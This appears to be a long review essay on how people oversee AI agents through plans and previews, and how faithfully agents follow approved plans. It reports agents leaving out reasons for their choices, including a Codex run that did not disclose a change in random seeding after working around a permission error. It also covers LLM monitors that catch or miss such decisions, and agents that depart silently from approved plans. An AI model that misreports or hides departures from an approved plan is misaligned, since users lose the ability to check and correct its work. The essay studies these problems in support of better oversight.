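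### Why a sensible plan earns too much trust

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the second, 12 people looked at the agent's finished work and judged whether its answers were correct. Six people justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process.

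Users have some reason to judge an answer by the plan behind it, because an absurd plan is a good sign that the answer is wrong. A sensible plan is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the plan looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible plan would then raise the probability that the answer is right from 70% to only 72%, while seeing an absurd one would lower it to 44%.

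Most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted the agent's plans whether or not they were flawed. Plans tend to look sensible because they leave out the details that could be wrong, such as which year's policy the model will use, and because models write fluently about bad ideas as well as good ones.

In the first Magentic-UI study, 12 people ran the agent themselves, and they saw and could edit its plan before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. They couldn't have caught this in the plan, because the agent made the estimate after they had approved it. The researchers had also asked them to run three tasks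 at once, which probably made the estimate harder to notice.

### Measuring misplaced trust

To measure how often people accept errors, researchers usually plant known errors in some outputs and leave the rest sound. Overreliance is the share of flawed outputs that people accept, and underreliance is the share of sound outputs that they reject. Each rate is misleading alone, because a person can have zero underreliance by accepting everything unread, or zero overreliance by rejecting everything.

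Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used this method to study AI plans for writing tasks. They recruited 214 people through Prolific in July and August 2025 and gave each of them five tasks. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three of the plans contained a planted error, and the draft always followed the plan:

| Task | Error in the plan | Effect on the draft |
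|---|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | None | – |
| Report on reviews of an app | One step says to emphasise the positives | A glowing report that plays down many complaints |
| Persuasive essay on importing medicines | None | – |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | No step for action items | No action items, although the mayor needs them |
| News summary for the Anne Frank House | Two irrelevant steps | A tribute to her spirit and her diary, when the museum wanted new findings |

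These errors are realistic. No step looks absurd by itself, so readers have to compare the plan with the request or the source material to spot the errors. For the app report, that meant reading nearly a thousand words of reviews.

After seeing the plan and the draft, participants rated how close each was to being ready. Later they rated both again and wrote feedback, with a bonus for good feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or, for a sound plan, correctly reported no problem. Writing "No feedback" every time would have been correct on two tasks out of five.

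### Questions that users must answer

Between the two ratings, most participants encountered a cognitive forcing function, a design element that makes users think about a question before they can proceed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had already tested three such designs on people making decisions with AI advice. The researchers expected people to accept less bad advice but like the interface less, and according to Ghosh and colleagues, that is roughly what they found. Welzel and Vincent (2026) similarly say forcing functions have had some success against overreliance. But those experiments mostly concerned a single recommendation, and a six-step plan gives people more to examine.

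Ghosh and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four conditions for all five tasks:

- **None** (60 people) had only a "Proceed" button.
- **Assumptions** (45 people) required participants to choose at least one step of the plan and identify what it took for granted.
- **WhatIf** (50 people) required them to name the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed.
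- **Both** (59 people) presented the Assumptions questions and then the WhatIf questions.

The planted error in the plan for the app report was the fifth step, "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". Participants in the Assumptions condition who chose this step had to say which assumptions lay behind it. One option was that highlighting positives keeps the team confident and that this matters most. Another was that a balanced view is more persuasive. Participants could also write their own answer.

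In the WhatIf condition, participants picked the most critical of the six steps from a list and typed a few words about the effect of changing it. They could also answer "No impact". Neither type of question had a right answer, and the software didn't tell participants whether they had found the error.

### Did the questions reduce overreliance?

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, overreliance was lowest with Assumptions questions and highest with WhatIf questions, and the difference between those two conditions was statistically significant. The difference between Assumptions and the control group, which answered no questions, was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that Assumptions questions worked better than WhatIf questions, but not that either type worked better than a "Proceed" button. The abstract's conclusion that Assumptions questions "most effectively reduced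 overreliance" is broader than these comparisons support.

The control group's rate was between the other two, so some of the significant gap may come from WhatIf doing worse than no questions. The reported effect size implies the gap was at most about 19 percentage points. The test also treats one person's answers to three flawed tasks as if they came from three people, which makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

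Underreliance was lowest with Assumptions too, and highest in the control group, but none of those differences was significant. With 45 people in one group and 60 in the other, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

#### An adjusted analysis that points the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that allows for repeated answers from the same person, differences between tasks, and participants' habits of thought and experience with AI. It should be the more reliable analysis. But it puts the four conditions in exactly the opposite order:

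| Condition | Rank by raw accuracy | Accuracy in the adjusted model | Odds ratio against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 0.45 |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 0.67 |
| None (control) | 3rd | 52% | 1 |
| WhatIf | 4th | 58% | 1.24 |

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are about 0.49 (0.33 / 0.67) for Assumptions and about 1.08 (0.52 / 0.48) for the control. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 0.45. Taken at face value, this ratio means the Assumptions questions made people considerably worse at judging the AI's work.

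The model's outcome was probably coded backwards, so that the percentages show how often people were wrong. The order of the tasks is also reversed, since people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors in the raw results but more accurate on them in the model. Adjusting for personal traits shouldn't reverse all the results like this. One passage in the appendix also describes the low figure for Assumptions as fewer mistakes. If the coding is reversed, accuracy was about 67% with Assumptions and 48% in the control group, a better result than the raw comparison suggests.

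The paper doesn't settle the matter. Elsewhere it states that Assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback, and it lists this as a key finding of the appendix. The significance tests conflict too. The odds ratio of 0.45 has a p-value of 0.002, but a second test of the same difference, corrected for multiple comparisons, has a p-value of 0.33. The correction should have raised the p-value only to about 0.01. Until somebody checks the data, the adjusted model can't support a claim in either direction.

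#### Hints and unplanted errors

The Assumptions questions may have helped partly because they included clues to the errors. GPT-4o wrote separate options for every step, and some nearly described the problem. For example, the council summary lacked action items, and one option under the last step was that action items "are not the focus of executive awareness". The WhatIf questions followed the same template for every task and contained no such clues.

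Ghosh and colleagues attribute the advantage of Assumptions to the kind of thinking it encourages, which is analysing an argument instead of testing a hypothesis. The advantage could instead arise because specific questions work better than generic ones, or because people find it easier to choose from a list than to type an answer. The comparison isn't necessarily unfair, since a real product could generate specific questions too.

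The drafts also had unintended flaws. The council summary describes the vote as unanimous, but the transcript records only that the motion carried. The supposedly sound essay on importing medicines, meant for health ministry executives, names the text file from which the model took its facts. A careful reader could reasonably object to either. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain how they scored such objections, and a strict coder could have counted a complaint about the file name as underreliance.

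#### Changing one's mind

People in the Assumptions condition were the most likely to change their rating of the plan and draft after answering the questions, and significantly more likely than the control group. The difference from the control group was no longer significant in an adjusted model. In that model, people who already knew AI tools well were less likely to change their rating. Surprisingly, so were people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking.

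A changed rating isn't necessarily a better one, since the measure counts changes in either direction. It treats someone who decides that a sound essay is bad the same as someone who notices that the app report ignores the complaints.

#### Effort and perceived helpfulness

The questions didn't significantly change the overall workload participants reported. Participants found the Assumptions questions less mentally demanding than both sets together, but not significantly less demanding than the WhatIf questions alone.

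Participants rated the combined version the most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. According to the abstract, users found WhatIf more helpful than Assumptions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Twelve other people tried both in interviews, and six liked Assumptions best while four preferred WhatIf.

### Reading the draft before the plan

When participants pressed "AI Assist Me", the plan appeared and then the draft. They rated the two together and could find a problem in either, so this experiment doesn't test the preview alone. For example, someone could notice that the app report was suspiciously positive without reading the plan.

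In the interviews, the 12 participants thought aloud as they worked with both a plan and a draft. Four read the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Five went to the draft first. The other three mostly used the plan as a reference, returning to it when needed. Seven of the 12 didn't look at the source material until the AI had produced its plan and draft, so they started their review without knowing what a good answer needed to contain.

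The forcing questions changed this behaviour somewhat. People who had skipped parts of the plan had to look at it to answer, and many also went back to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft of the app report without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, they returned to a step and realised that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the reviews. Another said the WhatIf questions "interrupted my thought process".

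Interviewees repeated the same two tasks under each condition, so they knew the material better each time. Their comments help explain how the questions can work but can't show which questions catch more errors.

People who see only a plan may examine it more carefully because they have no draft to read first, or they may approve it quickly because they expect to check the draft later. This experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it suggests that a plan displayed beside a finished draft will often go unread.

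### Listing requirements and assumptions

An interface can list the assumptions instead of asking users to work them out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in their second and third studies. Both were about how people review work that an agent has already finished, so their results apply to previews only indirectly.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A "citation" version described the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. For a question about museum membership, for example, the agent assumed the user didn't want to bring guests.

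| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart, which most resembles a plan, was the worst for finding errors. Its tidy diagram of sensible actions may have encouraged people to judge the process instead of the answer. The specification was the best for finding errors but also the slowest to use. Each summary came with its own three questions, so some of these differences may be due to how hard the questions were. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

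#### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the agent's ordinary record of text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click it to see the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong.

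| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. Based on the published averages, participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole gain. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so overreliance didn't change.

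People's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted did change. With the ordinary record, they were clearly less confident about these than about the right answers they accepted, and such doubts might lead a user to look again, or at least hesitate before acting on the answer. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes (Hedges' g), in which 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time people took when they caught an error, and 0.85 for their confidence when they missed one. With only 12 participants, all from one large technology company, the estimates are very uncertain. Only the effect on misplaced confidence has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and only just (0.01 to 1.88), so the apparent gain in speed could be chance.

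The green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account of its work, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. One participant accepted an answer after noting that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two interfaces.

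#### Assumptions in a preview

A list of assumptions could still improve a preview, because it can show decisions that the headings and steps don't. If the line "Uses the 2025 policy document" appeared under the outline of the parental-leave guide, the personnel officer could see that the model was using last year's rules. The line "Assumes that readers know how to apply" would explain why the section she wants is missing.

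A user who is shown a plan would still have to read it critically. Being able to edit the plan may encourage this, as it did for one data analyst in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment. Some participants in the third Magentic-UI study also asked to change the agent's requirements and assumptions, and three disagreed with assumptions it had made.

The list would also be incomplete. The model may leave out the assumption that matters, and a short list may wrongly reassure users, though two people in the third study suspected that something was missing when they saw few or no assumptions. A list shown before the work starts also can't include guesses the agent makes later, such as the price of a youth ticket at the aquarium.

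## Does the final answer match the preview?

Models usually follow a single clear instruction in a plan, but they often skip, reorder or add steps when the plan has several stages. Nearly all the measurements are of plans for agent tasks, and in many cases researchers or developers wrote the plan, not the model. There is much less evidence about outlines of text, and none of the experiments described here tested outlines of ordinary chat answers.

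### Three tests of fidelity

Suppose the personnel officer has cut the outline of her parental-leave guide to three headings: "What our company offers", "How to apply" and "Further reading". She can test the fidelity of the finished guide in three ways:

1. **The promised parts appear.** The guide has a proper section under each heading. A single line telling staff to contact her would fail this test for "How to apply".
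2. **Nothing important appears that the outline didn't announce.** A closing sentence that congratulates new parents is harmless. A paragraph warning that long leave may delay a promotion is not.
3. **Changing the outline changes the guide accordingly.** The legal history she deleted doesn't come back under "What our company offers", and the heading she added gets a section.

She can run the first two tests by comparing the outline with the guide. For the third, she also needs guides written from a different outline, and several from each outline, because two runs from the same outline can differ. As an invented example, suppose 9 out of 10 guides explain how to apply when the outline has a heading for it, and 8 out of 10 do when it doesn't. The guides written with the heading nearly always pass the first test, but the heading makes little difference.

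For written text, researchers have scoring methods that partly cover the first two tests. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of what a model's internal activity encodes about future text, includes a rubric for comparing two outlines by their coverage, order and subject. Someone could outline the finished guide and use the rubric to compare that outline with the preview. *LongEval* (2025) checks each section of a long text, including its length, against the outline the model received. But *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026), which covers seven writing systems, notes that it remains unclear how to evaluate an outline separately from the final text.

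### A faithful guide can still be wrong

The officer's guide could pass all three tests and still list six months' leave when the current policy allows three. The heading "What our company offers" fits either figure. The guide could also contain a view she dislikes, for example that leave is a favour that burdens colleagues. The headings wouldn't reveal either problem because they only name topics, not what the guide says about them.

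An output that follows its preview closely can also repeat the preview's errors. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, every draft followed its plan, including the draft whose plan told the model to emphasise positive reviews.

A list of the model's assumptions would expose some of these problems, but an outline of every claim would be as long as the guide.

### How closely do agents follow a plan?

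In the largest measurement, *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes reported software bugs, using four different models. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The system's developers wrote this plan, so the study shows how well agents follow a plan they are given rather than one they wrote.

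Liu and colleagues scored each run on three measures:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Order compliance** is the share of the planned phases that first occur in the right order relative to one another.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent either planned or performed. It falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

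The overall score is their geometric mean:

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

The same formula works for an outline. Suppose the officer approves four headings, and the guide covers three in order, omits the fourth and adds an unannounced section. The three scores are 3/4, 3/4 and 4/5, and the overall score is about 0.77. The missing section counts twice because it lowers both phase compliance and order compliance. The formula ignores quality, so a one-line section on how to apply would count as present.

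In one version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps. Even then, the models differed considerably. The first three scores in the table are for runs that fixed the bug.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall, bug fixed | Overall, bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
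| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Devstral-small completed almost every planned phase but often did extra work, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did extra work, but it left out about a fifth of the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially when the bug was easy.

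The reminders improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance compared with giving the plan only once, but made little difference to the other models' compliance. All four models fixed more bugs with reminders. On 31 problems from a harder benchmark, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. All four models are small or fairly old as of late 2026, so the best current agents may follow plans more closely.

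### Does a changed plan change the work?

The third test of fidelity is the most important for user control, because a user who edits a plan expects the edit to have an effect. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested this with pairs of plans for customer-service tasks and for tasks in applications such as email and travel booking. The plans in each pair differed only in which of two pieces of information the agent should look up first, and either order was allowed. The researchers also ran each task without a plan.

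On retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna behaved as follows:

| Plan | Runs in which the agent looked up A first |
|---|---|
| "A first" | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| "B first" | 0.3% |

Switching the priority changed the agent's choice by about 91 percentage points, but deleting the "A first" plan changed it by only 6, because the plan matched what the agent would have done anyway. A researcher who tested only the deletion might wrongly conclude that the agent barely responds to plans, a mistake Li and colleagues call the default trap. Across two models and three groups of tasks, switching the priority changed the choice by 60 to 99 points.

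The agent's default choice can be arbitrary. On another set of retail tasks, Luna looked up record A first in 97% of runs without a plan, but never did so when the researchers reversed the list of records. The plans controlled its choice almost completely in either order.

The officer could make the same mistake. If the model would have explained how to apply anyway, her new heading appears to have no effect. A better test is an edit that changes what the model would usually write, such as removing a section it normally includes.

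These results concern an early choice made while the plan was still in the model's context, so they don't show that an agent will follow a long plan to the end. On the retail and airline tasks, a single sentence stating the priority, without the rest of the plan, changed the choice by 87 to 100 points. Even early choices didn't always match the plan. In one hotel comparison, Luna asked for prices first whether the plan prioritized prices or ratings.

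Following the plan also didn't clearly improve results. Li and colleagues ran 40 tasks to completion, for a total of 1,080 runs. Compared with runs without a plan, success rates changed by anywhere from a loss of 19.4 points to a gain of 8.3. None of the changes on retail and airline tasks was statistically clear. On retail tasks, Luna succeeded 80% of the time without a plan and 76–78% with one.

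Agents seem to follow bigger changes less reliably. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan so that the test reproducing the bug came after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. When they removed this step from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini sometimes included it anyway, though less consistently than without a plan. Removing the step therefore had some influence, but leaving a step out of a plan doesn't forbid it.

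*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from whole plans. Three models wrote plans for 400 tasks that involve using software tools. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed the faults in each plan, and the model that wrote the plan revised it. When run under the same conditions as the originals, the revised plans scored higher on average, by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 on one benchmark and by 0.03 to 0.07 out of 1 on the other.

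Changing the plan therefore changed what the agents did, at least somewhat. The plans improved much more, with the share that an LLM judge rated correct rising by 10.5 to 40.5 percentage points. We can't tell from these figures whether the agents followed either version, because nobody compared their actions with the plan's steps. An agent might have ignored half of the revised plan and still scored higher.

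### Why outputs depart from previews

Some answers depart from their previews because of how the product is built. For example, it may generate the answer in a separate call that doesn't include the outline. Using one model for the outline and another for the answer makes a departure more likely. Training may not help. PLANTAIN's training, for example, didn't check that answers matched their plans.

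An agent's behavior also varies by chance. Li and colleagues found that agents given identical plans and inputs behaved differently on a second run in up to 18% of cases. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on 497 bugs. GPT-5 mini fixed 19% of the bugs in some runs but not in others, and DeepSeek-R1 did the same with 42%.

The model has more opportunity to drift from its plan during long tasks. By the twentieth step, the plan shares the context with file contents, error messages and the agent's earlier reasoning. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tried to measure how quickly a plan loses its influence. They asked a Llama model to write a plan at the start of simulated household tasks. Then they replayed the same actions with and without the plan in the conversation and compared the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

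The plan's presence made an average difference of 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 just before the second, on a scale where 0 means no difference. This drop doesn't prove that the model lost information about the plan, because the version without the plan still contained the agent's later reasoning, which could repeat parts of the plan, and the two conversations also differed in length. In a small test of a Qwen model, the difference grew over time.

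Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when software deletes older messages to save space, as it may have to do in long tasks:

| What the agent could still see | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The full history | 56.7% |
| Only the instructions and recent messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan didn't help, perhaps because the agent no longer knew which steps it had completed or what it had found. Liu and colleagues' reminders may have worked better because they didn't replace the rest of the history. But the comparison is loose because the studies used different models and tasks, and Mehta and Datta had too few records left to calculate how certain their figures were.

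An agent may also depart from its plan for a good reason, because it learns something during the work that makes the plan obsolete.

### When should a model depart from its plan?

Suppose the officer approves a plan that includes "extract the eligibility rules from the 2025 policy". While working, the agent finds a notice that a new policy has replaced that one. If the agent sticks to the plan, the guide will be out of date. If it switches to the new policy without telling her, the guide may be right, but she will believe it describes the 2025 rules. The agent should either switch and tell her, or stop and ask.

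An agent that departs from the plan should have a good reason and should also tell the user. Even a good reason doesn't remove the need to tell them, because they approved the original plan.

Liu and colleagues found some cases where a rigid plan led to worse results. The standard plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first, but the agent wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code without getting the test to pass. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Such cases were rare, and they suspect that some models had already seen the solutions in training.

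Runs that fixed the bug followed the standard plan significantly more closely than runs that didn't for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance with the plan as a warning signal and not try to maximise it.

A scoring method can avoid penalising an agent for changing its plan with good reason. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an LLM judge checks whether an agent followed its plan and, if replanning was necessary, whether it followed the revised plan. But the judge has to decide whether the revision was necessary, and an agent could score well by following a new plan that the user never saw.

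A binding plan suits actions that are hard to reverse and easy for software to block, such as sending an email. It suits research and writing less well, because what the agent will find is often unpredictable. Most tasks contain both kinds of work, so a user could fix certain limits and leave the method open. The officer might let the agent reorganise its reading freely, but require it to ask before it uses a different policy or emails anyone.

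Letting the agent revise its plan and report the changes works only if it notices that it has departed from the plan. It may not notice, or it may report the departure but miss the consequence that matters.

### Finding departures the agent doesn't report

For example, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Codex to compare a new search method with saved results from random search on 24 problems. The program failed with a permission error, so Codex switched to a backup method that ran the problems one after another. It reported the switch and said it had used the same configuration and random seed. But it didn't mention that the backup also changed how the program generated random numbers for each problem, which meant the comparison was no longer like for like.

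The researchers repeated the task with a review system attached to Codex. Before reporting its results, Codex had to complete an "adjustment review", in which it compared what it had done with the original plan and inspected the evidence. This time it found the change in the random numbers and corrected it. It then reran the comparison, which the new method still won, and told the user.

The system also reviews plans for gaps. In another task, the plan called for the best settings for a classifier without specifying whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases it finds) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and explained its choice afterwards. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, but recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user first.

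The review system helped in all five tasks the researchers tried, but they ran each task only once with the system and once without it, and they chose the kind of problems it was meant to catch. The system also gave Codex checklists and made it stop to review its work, so a simple instruction to check for changes might have provided some of the same benefit.

#### How the evidence graph works

The review system uses what Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Software that doesn't use an LLM divides the agent's record into pieces of evidence and groups them into behaviours. For a conversation, each behaviour consists of a demand, an action and a response. The software then groups related behaviours, links the groups and keeps references to the original record. An LLM monitor reads the graph to check the agent's work and flags decisions that the user should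 verify.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors. One test used a program with five behaviours changed so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

Another test used records of real coding sessions. In half of them, the agent had made a decision that the user should have been able to check, and in the other half it hadn't. Three monitors had to tell them apart:

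| Monitor | Decisions caught, ordinary record | Decisions caught, graph | False alarms, ordinary record | False alarms, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

The graph helped all three, but none would be a reliable safeguard. Luna flagged nearly every session, whether or not there was anything to check, while the other two missed more than 40% of the decisions that mattered. With 50 sessions of each kind, an 8-point improvement is four more sessions. The decisions that mattered also included assumptions and other choices that didn't necessarily depart from a plan.

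Better access to evidence probably won't fix the remaining failures in these sessions. In a separate analysis of the same three monitors, whenever a monitor failed to identify the right decision in a real session, its input already contained the evidence for that decision.

### Does a stated plan reflect an internal one?

Some features of a model's answer are predictable before the model starts writing. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple programs called probes on a model's hidden states after it had read the prompt. The probes could predict features such as the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, a choice of character in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. Dong and colleagues describe this as a form of planning.

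If a long answer can already be predicted from the model's internal state, a preview might warn the user. But a probe predicts a few features that researchers chose in advance, and doesn't find a list of headings that the model could copy out. The results also don't show that an outline written by the model would match the probe's predictions.

The final answer might not always match the preview. Li and colleagues cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a model's stated reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. A plan might do the same. In the experiment with the reversed list, the agent's choice without a plan depended heavily on which record came first. If such an agent wrote "check order A first" in a plan, the user might assume it had a better reason than the order of the list.

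A preview can be useful even if it doesn't reflect an earlier internal plan. Once the outline is in the context, it influences what the model writes, wherever it came from. The officer's own heading "How to apply" was never part of the model's internal plan, but it can still steer the guide. For her purposes, the three tests of fidelity matter more than whether the outline describes what the model would have done without it.

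A final answer can match its preview even when the preview gives a false reason. If the plan says "use the 2025 policy because it is the latest version", the officer may skip checking the date. If a newer version exists, the model could still use the document it named and pass every test of fidelity.

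## When is a preview worth the time and attention it takes?

A preview saves time if the model misreads requests fairly often and wrong outputs take long enough to correct. With plausible but invented figures, the break-even correction time is a little over five minutes. Below that, skipping the preview and correcting the answer is faster. The same arithmetic applies to outlines and plans. The closest experiments tested image previews, augmented-reality instructions and checks on an agent's work, not outlines of chat answers.

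### A condition for saving time

The user has to read the preview on every request, but it helps her only on some of them. It saves time on average if:

p × d × f × L > r + (1 − p) × e × h

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a mismatch | 0.3 |
| d | Chance that the user notices the mismatch in the preview | 0.5 |
| f | Chance that her correction reaches the output | 0.8 |
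| L | Time a wrong output costs her, beyond the time it takes to fix the preview | 600 or 60 seconds |
| r | Time to read the preview | 30 seconds |
| e | Chance that she spoils a good plan | 0.1 |
| h | Time she loses by spoiling it | 120 seconds |

Suppose the personnel officer makes 100 requests for long documents, and each wrong one loses her ten minutes (L = 600 seconds). The model misreads 30 of the requests. She notices 15 of the misreadings, and 12 of her corrections reach the output, which saves 7,200 seconds. Reading the previews takes 3,000 seconds. She also spoils 7 of the 70 good plans, which loses her another 840 seconds. Overall, she saves 3,360 seconds, or about 34 seconds per request.

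If she asks for short answers instead, a wrong one might waste only a minute of her time (L = 60). The same 12 corrections then save 720 seconds, and she has a net loss of about 31 seconds per request. She breaks even when L is 3,840 / 12 = 320 seconds.

The break-even point moves a good deal if one of the other values changes:

| Change | Break-even L |
|---|---|
| None | 320 seconds |
| She notices 80% of mismatches instead of 50% | 200 seconds |
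| She reads the preview in 10 seconds instead of 30 | 153 seconds |
| She never spoils a good plan | 250 seconds |
| The model misreads 10% of requests instead of 30% | 1,020 seconds |

The last row matters most as models improve. When a model misreads fewer requests, the user has fewer mistakes to catch, but she still has to read every preview. Previews would then be worth reading only for longer pieces of work. But people are also giving agents longer tasks, which raises L.

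### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is irreversible harm. One way to include it is to ask how much time the officer would give up to stop her agent from emailing a wrong guide to all staff. Suppose she would give up ten hours (36,000 seconds), and 1% of plans contain such a mistake. With the other values unchanged, the preview is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 36,000 = 144 seconds per request and takes about 42, so it is worth reading even though such mistakes are rare.

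The formula also gives every second equal weight. Thirty seconds of careful reading may be more tiring than several minutes of waiting, during which the officer can do something else. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, for instance, people who could edit the plan reported more mental demand and frustration. The savings may also go to someone other than the user. In the Excel study, plan mode took users longer but was cheaper to run.

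Feeling in control has some value too, and a user may reasonably accept a small loss of time for it.

### Fewer actions, but no time saved

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) is an early comparison of a generative model with and without previews. Participants used sliders to change a computer-generated face until it matched a target. The sliders had no labels, and each changed the face in a different way. One version had plain sliders, while the other added a strip of five small images to each slider, showing how the face would look at different positions. Moving one slider updated the images on all of them.

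The analysis covered 138 people, who each completed 14 tasks online, seven with plain sliders and seven with previews. The number of sliders rose from one to ten in each set. Half the participants started with the plain sliders and half with the previews.

With previews, people made an estimated 17% fewer slider movements and moved a slider past its correct position 28% less often. Both differences grew with the number of sliders. People with plain sliders tended to try them from top to bottom, and at first often moved further from the target. Those with previews were more selective about which slider to move next.

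However, Dang and colleagues found that previews had no significant effect on completion time, accuracy or reported workload. Each extra slider added about 22.5 seconds to a task, whether or not it had previews. People moved the sliders less when they had previews, but they probably spent some of the time this saved looking at the images. The previews also took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update, and a few people found them distracting. Still, of the 51 people who commented on how easy the sliders were to interpret, 37% said they preferred the previews and 8% preferred plain sliders.

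The formula suggests another reason the previews didn't save time. They were highly faithful, because the same model produced both the small images and the final face. But even an accurate preview can't save much time when the user can see a mistake and undo it in seconds by dragging the slider back.

*Foresee*, the study of augmented-reality previews, gives some support to this explanation. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary augmented-reality instructions, the same instructions with generated videos, and a full version that also previewed the consequences of mistakes. They found no significant differences in performance across painting, gameplay and cocktail making combined. In painting, however, people completed 83% of the steps without a recorded error using the full version, compared with 47% using only the ordinary instructions.

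Some painting mistakes take more work to fix because users notice them late. A sun drawn on the background layer looks fine until the user tries to move it, and then she may have to redraw part of the picture. But only eight people did the painting task in each version, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. The previews also showed the user's own actions, not an LLM's answer.

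### How often should an agent stop for a check?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of when an agent should stop during a long task and ask the user to check its work. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result.

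Most users looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo pattern.

#### The timing model

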